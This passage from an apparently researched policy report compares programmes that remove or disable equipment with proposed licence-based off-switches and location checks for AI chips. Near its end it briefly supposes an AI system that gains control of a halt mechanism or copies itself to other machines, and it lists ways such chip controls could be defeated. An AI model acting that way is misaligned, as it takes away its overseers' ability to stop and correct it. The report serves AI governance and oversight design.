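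Ukraine had given SpaceX no new reason to distrust these terminals, which were properly registered. Ukraine decides which terminals go on the approved list, but it cannot make SpaceX serve them.

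## Orders to remove equipment from networks and public bodies

A government that orders equipment out of telecoms networks or public offices usually knows who holds it, because the holders are companies it regulates or agencies it runs. It can write to all of them in a day and penalise those that disobey. But the holders have to do the physical work, whereas SpaceX could cut off Starlink terminals without knowing who held them. Most holders also cannot switch off the old equipment until a replacement is running. In the United States, carriers had finished only 42% of their projects to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment by June 2026, almost four years after the regulator approved the projects.

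### The American removal programme

Huawei and ZTE are Chinese makers of telecoms equipment, including the radios on mobile masts. American officials worry that the Chinese government could use this equipment to get into US networks. Techdirt's *Surprise* (2022) objects that nobody has proved the accusations of spying. Removing the equipment is therefore a precaution.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, began in 2019 by barring carriers from spending money from the Universal Service Fund, a federal subsidy for phone and internet service, on equipment from companies that threaten national security. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, signed in March 2020, then required the FCC to list dangerous equipment and to reimburse smaller carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of their Huawei and ZTE products. Carriers with up to 10 million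 customers can take part in this "rip and replace" programme, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Most of the programme consists of 126 applications from carriers that had no more than two million customers when they applied. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an order granting extra time, lists 22 of these applications from a single company, Viaero Wireless, so the group contains at most 105 carriers.

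### A budget that covered 39.5% of the cost

Congress provided $1.9 billion in 2020 to reimburse carriers for removing equipment, which was expected to cost $1.8 billion. Techdirt reported that carriers first claimed $5.6 billion. The FCC approved costs of $4.98 billion, but when it accepted the applications in July 2022, it could offer each carrier only 39.5% of that carrier's approved costs.

Congress covered the funding shortfall in December 2024 by letting the FCC borrow another $3.08 billion. Carriers received the first of that money on 8 May 2025, which gave them until 8 May 2026 to finish. The FCC repaid the loan that September, partly with money from an auction of radio frequencies (FCC, 2026).

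A carrier with 40% of its budget could replace the equipment on some masts, but it had to keep maintaining the Huawei equipment on the others without knowing whether the rest of the money would arrive. The shortage seems to have made carriers hold back. By 29 May 2026 the FCC had approved only $1.49 billion in claims, less than Congress had provided at the start, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Claims lag behind the work, so carriers had probably spent more than that. The FCC took about two weeks on average to review a claim in early 2026, so slow reviews do not explain the low figure.

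The projects needed full funding, but funding alone was not enough to complete them. More than a year after the FCC made the whole amount available, over half were still open.

### What the 42% measures

Carriers had certified 53 of the 126 projects as complete by 15 June 2026, up from 13 in the FCC's previous report in December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Open projects fell from 113 to 73 in about six months, a rate that would halve the number roughly every nine months. Most of the completions came as the May deadline approached, so the pace may not last. Only 12 projects had also completed the FCC's final closeout.

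The 42% understates how much equipment carriers have removed, because a project counts as complete only after removal, replacement and disposal. Two carriers had dealt with the security risk but still had incomplete projects. Advantage Cellular had removed all its Huawei and ZTE equipment by spring 2026 but was waiting for three pieces of replacement equipment. Nemont, a telephone cooperative, had finished removal and disposal but still had to install and test its new network.

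Counting by application also gives Viaero heavy weight. All 22 of its projects needed more time, and without them the completion rate would be 53 out of 104, or 51%. If Viaero finished its projects and no other company finished any more, the overall rate would rise from 42% to 60%. The FCC's report gives no total for radios, routers or other devices, so it can't be used to calculate a completion rate like those for cars and phones.

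Level 3 Communications is outside the group of 126. The FCC first rejected its applications for lack of money, then approved them in April 2025 with enough to cover 29.79% of its costs. The company has until 27 May 2027 to finish.

### Parts, crews and the need to keep service running

Carriers have to report their progress and problems every 90 days. The share reporting each of the main difficulties rose between the FCC's last two reports:

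| Difficulty | December 2025 report | June 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Getting replacement equipment | 17% | 35% |
| Finding workers | 9% | 15% |
| Weather | 4% | 15% |
| Permits and access to sites | – | 11% |

These figures may overstate how much conditions worsened. Carriers stop filing updates once they finish, so the later report draws more heavily on those with the worst problems. Carriers also had a reason to stress outside causes, because the FCC can grant an individual extension only for delays that are not the carrier's fault.

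The shortages were often of ordinary items. Northern Michigan University needed steel for its last three towers, and no other supplier could deliver it sooner. Nemont had to send back a truckload of equipment damaged on the way. Viaero struggled to get power distribution units, which AI data centre builders were also buying in large numbers. A crew cannot start on a mast until every part is there, so one late component can hold up several sites, and the crew may have gone elsewhere by the time it arrives. New Wave Net, a carrier in central Illinois, received its last equipment in April 2026, more than three months late, and then could not hire tower workers because they were busy on federal broadband projects.

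Carriers ordered to remove equipment usually have to build the replacement first to keep customers connected, unlike an operator closing a 3G network. Gogo, which provides internet service to aircraft, cannot run the old and new networks side by side. It has to finish the new network, test it in flight, get it certified by the aviation regulator and install software for its customers before switching the whole country over at once. In April 2026 it was still waiting for its supplier to deliver the final version of the software, which was already many months late.

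Texas 10, a small broadband company, avoided this problem by removing its equipment without replacing it, which can be much simpler if nobody needs the service afterwards. According to the FCC's *Texas 10, LLC* (2026), the company now has no operating income and expects to wind down by the end of the year.

### Britain's order to remove Huawei from 5G

In July 2020, Britain announced a ban on Huawei in 5G networks, with a deadline of the end of 2027. BT, the country's largest telecoms company, had said it would ideally have seven years but could probably manage in five, Telecoms Tech News reported. BT's chief executive thought that removing Huawei from all British telecoms networks would take at least ten years. Ministers argued that a shorter timetable would raise costs and the risk of disrupting mobile service, according to a written answer published by Parallel Parliament.

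The reason for the ban was partly practical. American sanctions had cut Huawei off from the US chip technology it relied on, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded that it could no longer manage the security of the company's products.

The ban became legally binding in October 2022, when the government sent a formal direction to 35 operators under powers created by the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) and ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024) give the main deadlines:

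| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Install no new Huawei equipment in 5G networks |
| 28 January 2023 | Remove Huawei from sites important to national security |
| 31 July 2023 | Limit Huawei to 35% of the 5G access network |
| 31 October 2023 | Limit Huawei to 35% of the full-fibre access network |
| 31 December 2023 | Remove Huawei from the network core |
| End of 2027 | Remove Huawei from 5G networks entirely |

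The access network connects customers, and the core directs traffic for the whole network. The government originally wanted operators to clear the core by January 2023 and meet the full-fibre limit by July. It allowed more time because a few operators might otherwise have had to cause outages, but it still expected most to meet the original dates.

ISPreview reported in January 2024 that BT had missed the extended deadline for its core network, although its mobile network, EE, had met the 35% limit for 5G. In March 2025 an opposition MP asked how much progress each of the 35 operators had made and whether BT would be fined. The telecoms minister, Chris Bryant, replied that he believed the country was on track for 2027 but would not discuss individual companies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Electronic Communications (Networks and Services) (Designated Vendor Directions) (Penalties)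 Order 2025* (2025).

The government has published no figures to support that view. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, collects progress data and reports it to the minister. When someone asked which of the four big mobile companies had broken the rules, Ofcom replied that it held no such list and that the government department would (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). It added that national security might justify refusing future requests. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether operators have removed 50% or 95% of the Huawei equipment from their 5G networks.

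The 35% limits are also a poor guide to how much equipment operators have removed, because an operator can meet them by adding other makers' products. If an operator has 100 access units, 50 of them from Huawei, and installs 43 more from other suppliers, Huawei's share falls to 35% although all 50 units are still running. The order requires full removal only from 5G and certain sensitive parts of the network, so Huawei equipment could remain in fibre networks after 2027 even if every operator complied.

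### CISA's directive on unsupported devices

On 5 February 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to remove "edge devices" that their makers no longer support. These devices sit where an organisation's network meets the internet or another outside network. They include routers, firewalls, switches and wireless access points, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. Once the maker stops issuing security updates, newly discovered flaws remain unfixed. The FBI warned in a fact sheet issued with Britain's NCSC that hackers working for foreign states use such devices to enter networks and stay there.

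The directive, BOD 26-02, required agencies to first install supported software wherever the maker still offered it, unless an update would disrupt a critical function. This can let agencies keep a device if only its software is out of support. Within three months, by early May 2026, agencies had to send CISA an inventory of their unsupported devices, based on a list CISA had drawn up. The order also covers equipment that contractors run for agencies, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate*.

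According to GuidePoint Security's *What is CISA BOD 26-02?*, agencies then have to remove devices in two rounds, by February and August 2027, and report using a CISA template. They must also manage the life cycle of the devices they keep so that they can replace them before support ends. Otherwise, unsupported devices would build up again after each round of removals.

CISA does not appear to have published how many agencies met the May deadline or how many devices they found. The nearest evidence concerns a different rule, from the White House budget office, that required agencies to list their internet-connected equipment, such as building controls and laboratory instruments, by September 2024. *Internet of Things* (2026), by the congressional watchdog GAO, found that two years after that deadline only 15 of 22 agencies had an inventory. Only seven had met all the requirements, which included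 keeping the inventory up to date and recording details such as software versions.

Edge devices should be easier to count, since IT departments normally buy and manage them, and CISA has given agencies a list of models to look for. Still, the GAO's findings suggest that even an organisation that isn't trying to hide its equipment may take years to list it.

CISA has acted faster in an emergency. In 2025, after finding that flaws in certain Cisco firewalls posed an unacceptable risk, it issued *ED 25-03*, which required agencies to identify the firewalls immediately, check them for intruders and disconnect any that Cisco no longer supported. An agency can unplug a device much sooner than it can replace it, but it has to manage without the device in the meantime. BOD 26-02 allows a year or more largely because agencies have long tolerated the risk it addresses.

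### Who pays, who checks and what happens to latecomers

| | US carriers | British operators | US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | FCC, within approved costs | Operators | Agencies, apparently from existing budgets |
| Who checks | FCC, with audits and inspections | Ofcom gathers data and ministers decide | Agencies report to CISA |
| Published progress | 42% of projects complete | None by operator | None |
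| If a deadline is missed | Extension, or sanctions if the carrier is at fault | Possible fine based on turnover | No published fine |

Britain avoided a dispute over public funding by leaving operators to pay. BT estimated that an earlier, milder restriction on Huawei would cost it £500 million. A large company can spread such a cost over several years, but a rural American carrier might be unable to pay for a new network. The American subsidy also produces better evidence of the work, because carriers have to document it to get their money and the law requires the FCC to report to Congress every 180 days.

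Regulators have enforced these orders less strictly than they have threatened to. An American carrier that breaks the rules and does not correct the violation can lose all its reimbursement and be excluded from other subsidies. In March 2026 the FCC's *Enforcement Bureau and Wireline Competition Bureau Joint Enforcement Advisory for Rip-and-Replace Program* (2026) warned carriers that extensions would be hard to obtain. The FCC refused two requests that month, but most carriers that missed the May deadline got more time.

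The FCC said in May that it expected to grant no further extensions, but by September it had granted some, according to *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (Neenan, 2026). The law limits each extension to six months, which would run out on 8 November, but Viaero had already promised to remove its Huawei equipment only by the end of 2026. The FCC has little to gain from ruining a carrier that is waiting for parts, since the carrier's customers would lose service and the equipment might stay on the masts.

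Britain could not easily have fined BT when the company missed its deadline. Fines depend on a company's turnover, but until 2025 no rules defined turnover for this purpose. The minister was still asking Parliament to approve a definition more than a year after BT's deadline. No fine seems to have been announced since.

CISA is in a different position because it deals with other federal agencies. It can press an agency that falls behind, but a fine would leave an agency that is short of money with even less to spend on replacing its routers.

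### Whether removed equipment is destroyed

Removing a Huawei radio from a mast protects that network, but the radio may still work. If the carrier sells it, the buyer's network takes on the same risk. Similarly, an unsupported router is just as insecure in its next owner's office. Removal therefore neutralises these devices only until someone reconnects them.

The American programme is the only one of the three with a clear published rule against reuse. Carriers must make the equipment permanently inoperable and may not send working equipment to foreign networks. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Best Practices for Equipment Disposal* (2021) recommends that carriers wipe equipment that stores data, physically destroy it and recycle the remains. Equipment that only processes data does not need wiping, and parts that do neither can go straight to recycling, provided nobody can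 reconnect them. The FCC also advises carriers to use American disposal companies and keep inventories, transport records and certificates of destruction.

Equipment in a warehouse still counts as operable under these rules, and disposal can hold up completion. Pasadena ISD, a school district in the programme, was nearly finished in April 2026 when its disposal company announced a delay of one or two months.

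Some equipment goes missing before it is destroyed. Texas 10 certified that it had removed and disposed of all the equipment, but it had lost some and never found it. It had not claimed money for disposing of the missing items, and it cooperated once the FCC asked about them. In July 2026 it agreed to pay $10,000. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reports a similar case, in which the company could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its equipment and agreed to pay $11,000. In both cases, equipment that was accounted for on paper might still work.

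Inspections are meant to catch such gaps, but they require the carrier's cooperation. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications for refusing to let inspectors into two sites. Stealth had submitted more than 170 reimbursement filings by November 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast. The sums in all three cases are small for a programme that has approved almost $1.5 billion in claims, but the FCC can demand far more from a carrier that refuses to correct a violation.

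The British government's summary of its order lists no duty to destroy Huawei equipment, and the main steps in CISA's directive are for removing devices from federal networks. Operators and agencies may well destroy what they remove, but neither government seems to have published how much they have destroyed, stored or sold. *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech* (Deng, 2026) reports that the FCC extended its import ban to older Huawei and ZTE models in June 2026. That should make it harder to import second-hand units into the United States, but it does not stop a British operator's old equipment from going to a network in another country.

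## Permission that expires, from certificates to off-switches for AI chips

A Huawei radio that a carrier removes from one mast will still work on another. A device that needs regular permission to run is harder to reuse, because its new holder has to get the permission renewed. Researchers have proposed AI chips that work this way, but nobody seems to have built one. Many ordinary devices already depend on digital certificates that expire. When certificates for Google's Chromecast and Microsoft's Windows expired in 2025 and 2026, the results were very different.

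### Stop commands and withheld renewals

An authority can stop a distant device by sending it a command or by not renewing its permission. A command won't reach a device that is switched off, disconnected or shielded from radio signals, and a holder who expects the command can block it. Withholding a renewal requires no message, so the device stops when its current permission runs out, wherever it is. A holder who shields the device from commands may also cut off its renewals.

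Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 devices are offline. A stop command won't reach them, so they keep running. If every device needs a renewal to keep running, those 5,000 stop too when their permission runs out, but so does any honest owner's device that is offline when its permission expires.

Engineers call this arrangement a dead man's switch, after the controls that stop a train when the driver lets go. SpaceX's approved list in Ukraine worked similarly, but an AI chip, unlike a Starlink terminal, can do its main job without any outside service. The check therefore has to be inside the chip, where the holder can try to defeat it.

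### The Chromecast certificate

A Chromecast is a small device that plugs into a television and plays video chosen on a phone. Apps first check that the device is genuine, using a chain of certificates in which each one is used to verify the next. One certificate in the chain for the second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio was valid only from 12 March 2015 to 9 March 2025, as Cybersecurity News reported. *Chromecast chaos* (Cluley, 2025) reports that when it expired, owners around the world saw a message calling their Chromecast an "untrusted device". The hardware was undamaged, and nobody had sent a command to disable it.

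Google began sending out a fix on 13 March and expected it to reach all users the next day, five days after the expiry (Google, 2025). Many owners had already tried a factory reset and could not set the device up again until they got a new version of Google's phone app, which was due to reach everyone on 20 March. Google does not seem to have published how many devices failed or how many it repaired.

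The devices could fail while offline, but they had to connect to receive the repair. A Chromecast in a drawer would have stayed broken until somebody plugged it in and let it update.

Owners also found a way around the expiry. One wrote on Google's support forum that people could set up a reset Chromecast by changing the date on the phone or tablet that ran the app. A licence meant to stop a hostile holder therefore cannot depend on a clock that the holder controls.

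### Windows computers that outlived their certificates

Secure Boot is a Windows feature that checks the software a computer loads as it starts, to stop malicious code from taking over before the operating system loads. It relies on certificates stored in the computer's firmware. Every Windows device with Secure Boot carried the same Microsoft certificates from 2011, according to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025). They expired on 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft prepares to refresh Secure Boot’s digital certificate* (2026) put the number of devices involved at more than a billion.

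These expiries did not disable the computers. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a computer without the new certificates still starts, runs programs and installs ordinary updates. It only stops receiving new protection for the start-up process. *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) confirmed after the last expiry that computers with only the old certificates were still starting. An expiry date disables a device only if the device, or a service it needs, is programmed to stop working after that date.

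Microsoft introduced the replacement certificates in stages over about two years because faulty firmware could make the update fail. In June 2026 it extended the automatic update to most supported consumer PCs, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026). Microsoft then blocked the update on some machines where it failed. Collins's *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (2026) reports that some older PCs that their manufacturers no longer update may never be able to install the new certificate.

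There seems to be no worldwide completion rate, but Microsoft's *Keeping the enterprise secure by default* (2026) gives figures for the roughly 500,000 Windows devices the company manages internally. A pilot on about 35,000 of them had a 95% success rate. The main rollout began in February 2026. After 70 days, 86% of the devices had the new certificates, and by 13 August 97% did, leaving about 15,000 without them.

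The number of devices without the new certificates therefore halved about every 25 days at first and about every 50 days later. Even the early pace may overstate how fast the campaign updated devices, because some were new enough to have come with the certificates. Microsoft owned these machines, wrote the update and could monitor most of them remotely, yet it still had what it called a "long tail" of meeting-room systems and virtual machines.

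If the expiry had stopped computers from starting, and the rest of the world had matched Microsoft's 97%, about 30 million of the billion devices would have failed, nearly all of them belonging to people who had done nothing wrong. Other certificates, which let computers recognise genuine Windows Update servers, expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* warns that some versions need attention from IT staff to stay connected. A computer that misses this change could lose the connection Microsoft would normally use to repair it.

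### Petrie's off-switch, step by step

In September 2025 Petrie published a design for an AI chip that cannot keep working without renewed permission. The design spreads thousands of small circuits called security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. An authoriser, which could be a national regulator or a group of governments, decides which chips may run.

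1. When the chip is switched on, the usage allowance in every block is zero.
2. Each block generates a random number. The chip passes these numbers to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for each number and sends the licences back.
4. Each block checks the signature with a matching public key that the manufacturer has built into the circuit. If the licence is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
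5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block halts the part of the chip that it controls.

The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice, because the block will require a different number next time. Each number has 128 bits. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each and every block used two licences a day, they would use about 36 trillion numbers in five years. The chance that the next number matched any of those would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

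The allowance is a number of operations, so a holder could not extend it the way the Chromecast owners did, by changing a date. The chip also never needs to connect to the internet. In an emergency, according to Petrie, someone could carry the numbers and licences back and forth on a storage device.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking the signature. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the total, and Petrie estimates that they would take up about the same share of the chip's area.

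The large number of blocks is meant to make tampering impractical. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits, then repeat this on every other chip, whereas most computer security fails if an attacker finds one way in. Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block, so that a flaw in one type of cryptography would not unlock the whole chip. The design is meant mainly to resist a well-funded private group working in secret. Resisting a government with its own chip industry is a more ambitious aim.

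### The firmware version and other licensing designs

An earlier design, from Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), needs no new hardware because a firmware update would add the licence check. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or just under seven days on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Petrie thought a basic version would take about three months to develop and chipmakers could deploy the system within a year. The H100 already seemed to have the necessary security features, judging by public documents.

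The firmware version could reach chips that customers already own, but only if they install the update, and recalls have the same weakness. Petrie suggests making the update a legal requirement, or a condition of the warranty and of approval to buy more chips. None of these would put much pressure on a smuggler, who has no valid warranty and buys through shell companies. Once updated, the chip stops by default, like one with built-in blocks.

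Existing chips also have little secure memory for recording which licences they have used. Petrie guesses that there may be tens or hundreds of spare bits, each of which the chip can change only once. If each licence uses one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits could accept only 100 licences. For those to cover five years, each would have to run for about 18 days, so daily licences may be impossible. Alternatively, the chip could request fresh authorisation each time it starts, but this makes the system more complicated.

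Other designs differ mainly in where the check takes place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which Petrie wrote with three colleagues, proposes adding a "guarantee processor" that supervises the AI chip from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could enforce licences and prove to outsiders how much computing a company had used. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, RAND, an American research institute, proposed cutting a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires.

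| Design | Where the check takes place | When permission runs out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's firmware version | Existing chip's firmware | Chip halts | Holder must install it, and physical attacks may defeat it |
| Petrie's embedded blocks | Thousands of circuits across the chip | Essential functions halt | Needs a new generation of chips |
| Guarantee processor | One processor in a protected enclosure | Chip stops | Single point of failure |
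| RAND's licence | Existing usage counters with added controls | Performance falls to 1% | Counters were not designed to resist tampering |

This assessment of the last two designs' weaknesses is Ansari's. One protected processor is easier to shield than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who gets past its protection defeats the whole system. Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules, where owners cooperate, and the enclosed processor for international agreements, where they may not.

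*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using such licences as a "pause button". Each chip would get a budget of calculations, and its owner would have to apply to a national regulator or treaty body for more. Governments could then halt the largest AI projects by issuing no more licences, without finding the chips. CNAS describes a milder use, in which the authority renews a licence only if the owner has installed the latest security updates. This requirement could have helped with the neglected machines that kept the Windows campaign from finishing.

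### How long a licence should last

The length of a licence determines how quickly chips stop. Suppose that each licence lets a chip run for *L* days, that the authoriser issued the licences at evenly staggered times and that owners renew only at the last moment. If renewals end today, each chip has between zero and *L* days left. The average is *L*/2, and every chip has stopped after *L* days. The share still working after *t* days, up to *L*, is:

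1 − t/L

If 100,000 chips run on 30-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, about 3,300 stop each day once renewals end. Half have stopped after 15 days, 90% after 27 and all after 30. A recall that reached half of the remaining chips every 30 days would need more than six months to reach 99%. Licences avoid that slow final stretch unless a chip is wrongly renewed or its holder defeats the lock.

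An outage at the authoriser has the same effect on a chip as a deliberate refusal. If the service fails for *D* days, *D*/*L* of the chips stop, or all of them if *D* is longer than *L*.

| Licence length | Average time to stop | All chips stopped | Chips lost in a 12-hour outage | Chips lost in a 3-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 50% | 100% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 7% | 43% |
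| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 2% | 10% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 0.6% | 3% |

Short licences suit an emergency, but every chip then depends on a renewal service that must almost never fail. Long licences keep chips running through outages but give a thief or a dangerous AI system weeks of extra use. If 10,000 chips had 30-day licences with an average of 15 days left, the unused time would add up to 150,000 days of computing on one chip, or 15 days for the whole cluster.

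Owners can protect themselves from outages by renewing early. If every chip always has at least three days in reserve, a three-day outage won't stop any of them. With this reserve and seven-day licences, the chips would take between three and ten days to stop after a refusal, or 6.5 days on average. Whatever the licence length, chips that can all survive a three-day outage will also keep running for at least three days after a deliberate refusal. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links as a backup.

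Some holders could stretch these times. Because the allowance counts use, a chip run at half speed would last about twice as long, although it would do the same total work. Holders might also save licences in case renewals end. Under the firmware version, someone with three unused 30-day licences could run a chip for up to 120 days. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing new ones. The later design makes saving harder because each licence is tied to a number the block has just generated, but the authoriser would still have to limit how much allowance a block could build up.

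Both of Petrie's designs erase a chip's unused allowance when the power goes off, so a power cut during a licensing outage could leave a data centre unable to restart, even with 90-day licences. After a restart, all its licences would begin at the same time, so its chips would later stop together instead of gradually.

An authority could use this to stop chips faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists unplugging a data centre as a simple form of emergency shutdown, and outsiders could check it by measuring the site's power use. Unplugging needs no special chips, but somebody has to know where the data centre is and be able to cut both its main and backup power. It also stops every other computer in the building. Ordinary chips could run again as soon as the power returned, while chips with Petrie's blocks would stay off until the authoriser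 approved them again.

### What could go wrong

None of the chip designs is close to routine use. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and classed off-switches as plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. Two years earlier, Petrie had suggested that a firmware version could be ready within a year. The review cites an estimate that the usage meters these designs need would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. On those figures, a project started now would reach broad coverage in five and a half to eight years. Chips already in use lack the embedded blocks, and no software update can add them.

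Another danger is that somebody could destroy every copy of the signing keys. The authoriser could then issue no more licences, and all the chips would stop permanently as their allowances ran out. Daily licences would leave less than a day, on average, to recover a backup. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted copies of the keys in several places.

Theft of a key would have the opposite result, because the thief could issue unlimited licences to any chip that accepted it. The damage would be hard to undo with embedded blocks, since the manufacturer has built the matching public key into the circuit. An update could give the firmware version a new public key, but a holder who was using the stolen key would have no reason to install the update. Petrie proposes different keys for different batches of chips. With 20 equal batches, the theft of one key would expose 5% of the chips.

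Petrie also suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. A thief would then need several keys, but any one party could halt every chip by refusing to sign. The 2024 paper therefore mentions a rule requiring signatures from only two-thirds of the approved regulators. With nine regulators, a thief would need six keys, and four regulators acting together could block all renewals. Both thresholds are safer than relying on a device maker's single command channel, which an attacker can capture.

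A design flaw in the blocks could stop chips that have valid licences, and their owners could do little about it because the blocks are designed to prevent bypassing. Some isolated data centres might also object to sending out random numbers, which could conceal stolen data. Petrie puts the amount at roughly 10 kilobytes. At 16 bytes per number, that is enough for about 600 blocks, but a chip with 10,000 blocks would have to send 160 kilobytes at each renewal.

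A licence also cannot prevent fraud by the applicant. A chip smuggler could apply through a shell company, much as Russian forces used paid intermediaries to register Starlink terminals. Petrie suggests surprise inspections, after which a regulator could stop renewing the licences of any missing chips. Ansari describes another proposal, which would disable any chip whose location nobody can verify. Either check would force a smuggler to keep up the deception at every renewal, whereas today fooling an inspector once may be enough.

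## How far the precedents apply to AI chips

An AI chip in a known data centre should be easier to switch off than a recalled car, because one company controls thousands of chips and can cut their power. Smuggled chips are harder to disable than any device in the earlier cases, because their holders are hidden, have paid a great deal for them, and can run them without any outside service.

### The known chips and the hidden ones

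Researchers often count computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were probably running. If sales have kept growing at their recent pace, the total will be around 50 million by the end of 2026.

Most of these chips are in large data centres with known operators. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's new computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Three of the best-known AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all three had stopped every chip they used, about three-quarters of the world's running AI computing power would have kept running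 elsewhere.

Epoch AI's central estimate is 466,000 smuggled chips, or 660,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 3% of the world total but roughly a third of China's. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations cover only about 157,000 chips, and two cases, involving Megaspeed and employees of the server maker Supermicro, account for some 130,000 of those. Small dealers may matter more than this suggests, because they are easier to miss.

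Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap does not prove smuggling, because two countries often record the same trade differently.

| | Recalled cars | Galaxy Note 7 | Russian-held Starlink terminals | Chips in known data centres | Smuggled chips |
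|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holders | Millions of drivers | Individual buyers | Military units | Companies with thousands each | Dealers and users, many unknown |
| Connection | Not needed | Usually online | Essential | Usually online | Can stay offline |
| Value | A household's transport | Up to $890 | Cheap to replace | Roughly $25,000 to $30,000 each | Up to about $50,000 each |
| Records | Often out of date | Mostly good | In other people's names | Mostly good | False or missing |
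| Reason to resist | Inconvenience | Attachment to the phone | Military need | Lost income | Loss of scarce, costly chips |

The chip prices are averages from smuggling cases in Epoch AI's list, so they are only a rough guide to what lawful buyers pay.

The order to remove Huawei equipment is the closest precedent for the known chips, since a government can write to every large holder. A data-centre operator can act much faster than a mobile carrier because it can stop a chip without dismantling anything. It would still lose income and let down its customers, so it might dispute an order it considered unnecessary.

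Most of the methods that worked on drivers and phone owners would fail with smuggled chips. Reselling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so holders there do not face the kind of penalty that Japanese and Australian drivers faced. A refund would have to be generous, because one dealer's customers paid about $103 million for chips that originally cost about $50 million. Anyone who accepted a refund would also risk exposing their supplier.

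### What operators can stop today

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI knows which machines are running the job, can reach them all at once and needs nobody else's approval. Similar conditions let the KA-SAT attackers disable tens of thousands of modems in under an hour.

The order stops a job but leaves the chip working, so the chip could be running something else a minute later. Stopping the job may be enough when an AI system misbehaves during training, provided the system has not gained control of the halt mechanism or copied itself to another company's machines. The 35 seconds do not include the time staff need to notice the problem and decide to act.

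If the chips themselves had a dangerous flaw, operators would have to keep them off until a repair or replacement arrived, and the pressure to restart them would grow daily. American carriers left Huawei radios running for years because they had no replacements, and AI companies might be just as reluctant to leave most of their computing power idle.

### Finding chips without stopping them

Location verification is the most developed proposal for the hidden group. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a ping-based version, in which the chip proves its identity each time it replies to a trusted server and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond puts the chip within about 100 kilometres. Slow network equipment can only make a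 chip seem farther away than it is.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that the checks would generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also warns that the checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends combining pings with physical inspections to follow up leads.

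Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's three authors, explained the comparison to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). The team judged several approaches, including video inspections and satellite positioning, on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, pings always detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did.

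The location verification method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to CSET findings reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It therefore cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. It cannot show who is using a chip either, which matters when a Chinese company rents computing power in another country. A well-funded adversary might also make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

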